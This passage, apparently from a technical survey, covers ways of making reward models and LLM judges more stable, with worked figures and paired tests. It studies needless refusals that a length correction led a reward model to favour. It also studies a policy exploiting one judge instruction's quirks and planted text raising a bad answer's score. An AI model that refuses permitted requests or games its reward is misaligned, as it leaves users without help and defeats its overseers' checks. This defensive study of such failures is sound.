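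The serious side effect was a drop in accuracy on safety prompts that a model should answer instead of refusing. Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, and normal accuracy from 92.2% to 75.4%. Both answers in a normal comparison have the same style, so the drop in normal accuracy means the model had become worse at scoring a helpful answer above a needless refusal.

Wang and colleagues traced most of the loss in normal accuracy to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. The longer answer in these pairs was usually better because it answered the question, but a correction for length had reduced their average weight to 0.27 as if they were examples of bias. When the researchers reset these weights to 1, the loss shrank from 16.8 points to 4.5, and the overall gain on hard comparisons remained.

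They also tried setting a separate target for each kind of prompt and level of difficulty. This protected the safety prompts and still raised hard accuracy by 10.2 points, but it lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler version. RewardBench 2 is the more independent test because the targets came from RM-Bench, though the researchers also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

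Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours. Without new estimates, the simpler set of weights also raised hard accuracy by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma 2 model and 13.6 points for a larger one. For a Llama model, the gain was only 2.8 points.

### Normalising answers before checking

Normalising converts different forms of a text into one standard form before they reach the verifier. If two answers become identical, any remaining difference in verdict must come from chance, a guarantee that none of the training methods gives.

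The benefit is clearest for rule-based checkers. Removing full stops and line breaks from the end of an answer takes almost no effort and would prevent some of the wrongful rejections in Xin's audit.

A rule that is safe at the end of an answer can be harmful inside it. Deleting every space turns "3 1/2" into "31/2", which is 15.5. Deleting Markdown's double asterisks turns "2**3", which means 2 to the power of 3 in Python, into "23". Indentation in Python also carries meaning:

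```
for price in prices:
    total += price
print(total)
```

This program prints one total at the end. Indenting the last line would make it print a running total after every price. If a normaliser deletes the spaces at the start of each line, both versions become the same text, and neither will run. A normaliser should leave code blocks unchanged or use a tool that can parse the programming language.

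A developer could remove the Markdown from both answers before a judge or reward model scores them. This would remove the effect of bold text and headings but leave differences in length and tone. It would also hide a failure when the user had asked for a table and only one answer provided one. One solution is to score content on the stripped text and check format requests on the original.

### Fixing one instruction or averaging over several

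The easiest way to make a judge's verdicts more stable is to fix its instruction, publish the exact text and use it for every system. Others can then repeat the evaluation, and nobody can try several wordings and report the most flattering one. But fixing the instruction hides the effect of wording without removing it. In *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, two memory systems each came first under their own project's judge prompt, so publishing either prompt would not have shown which system was better.

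Averaging over several instructions reduces the effect itself. Suppose wording shifts the margin between two answers with a standard deviation of 0.3, and chance shifts it from call to call with a standard deviation of 0.6. With K wordings, both answer orders and R repeats of each combination, the average margin has a standard deviation of

√(0.3²/K + 0.6²/(2KR))

This assumes that the shifts are independent and that any preference for the first answer is constant, so that using both orders cancels it. Ten calls give a standard deviation of 0.35 with one wording and 0.23 when spread over five. Repeating one wording more times cannot bring it below 0.3, so it is usually better to spread a fixed number of calls over more wordings.

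Averaging over wordings can't remove an error that they all share. Suppose a judge chooses the better of two answers under 60% of possible wordings. A majority vote over 5 random wordings is then right 68% of the time, and a vote over 25 is right 85% of the time. But if a bias toward long answers makes the judge choose the worse answer under 60% of wordings, using more wordings makes the verdict more stable while raising its error rate, from 68% with 5 wordings to 85% with 25.

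The wordings also have to express the same standard. Averaging verdicts from an instruction that puts accuracy first and one that puts helpfulness first mixes two standards, which may not be what the developer wants.

In reinforcement learning, ten calls for every comparison may take too much compute. An option that needs fewer calls is to use one wording for all the answers to a question and change the wording between questions or training steps. Group-based training compares rewards among answers to the same question, so any shift common to those answers would cancel. Changing the wording would also give the model less chance to exploit the quirks of one instruction. Both effects need testing.

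### Scoring by backward inference

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLIP, a method that scores an answer without asking a judge to rate it. FLIP shows a language model only the answer and asks it to infer the instruction that would have produced it. The score is the F1 word overlap between the inferred instruction and the real one, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both.

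Across 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters, FLIP averaged 34.5% on four parts of RewardBench 2, where choosing at random among four answers gives 25%. The best way of using the same models as judges averaged 21.0%. FLIP is an improvement for very small models, but it is still a weak verifier. It also stayed ahead when researchers planted text in a bad answer to raise that answer's score.

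Higher accuracy doesn't make the method stable, because the score depends directly on the words in the inferred question. For example, if the model infers "Name two animals that live in the ocean" from one answer and "Identify animals that inhabit the sea" from another, the scores can differ even though the questions mean nearly the same thing.

| Real question | Score of first answer | Score of second answer |
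|---|---|---|
| Name two animal species that live in the ocean | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea | 0.47 | 0.80 |

The two questions mean the same thing, but the ranking reverses. A measure of similarity in meaning might reduce this problem, though it would also be sensitive to wording in its own way. For now, the evidence that backward inference makes a small model more accurate is stronger than the evidence that it makes verdicts more stable.

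### Testing for lost judgement

Each remedy needs two closely matched tests, one where the verdict should stay the same and one where it should change. The second test should target the information the remedy is most likely to remove.

| Remedy | Verdict should stay the same | Verdict should change |
|---|---|---|
| Training on paraphrases | A faithful paraphrase replaces the better answer | The replacement omits the word "not" and becomes false |
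| Suppressing Markdown | Both answers lose their bold text | The user asked for a table, and the better answer loses its table |
| Correcting for length | The better answer gains empty filler | The better answer loses a step that the user needs |
| Reweighting preference pairs | A helpful answer becomes shorter but stays complete | A needless refusal replaces the helpful answer |
| Normalising | A line break follows the final result | A change of indentation makes a program wrong |
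| Averaging over instructions | A new wording asks for the same judgement | The better answer gains a serious error |

The developer should run both tests on the same items before and after applying the remedy. Suppose harmless changes flipped 12% of verdicts before the remedy and 5% after it, but the share of serious errors the verifier caught fell from 90% to 75%. The remedy would make a leaderboard more stable, but it would also make a training reward easier to exploit.
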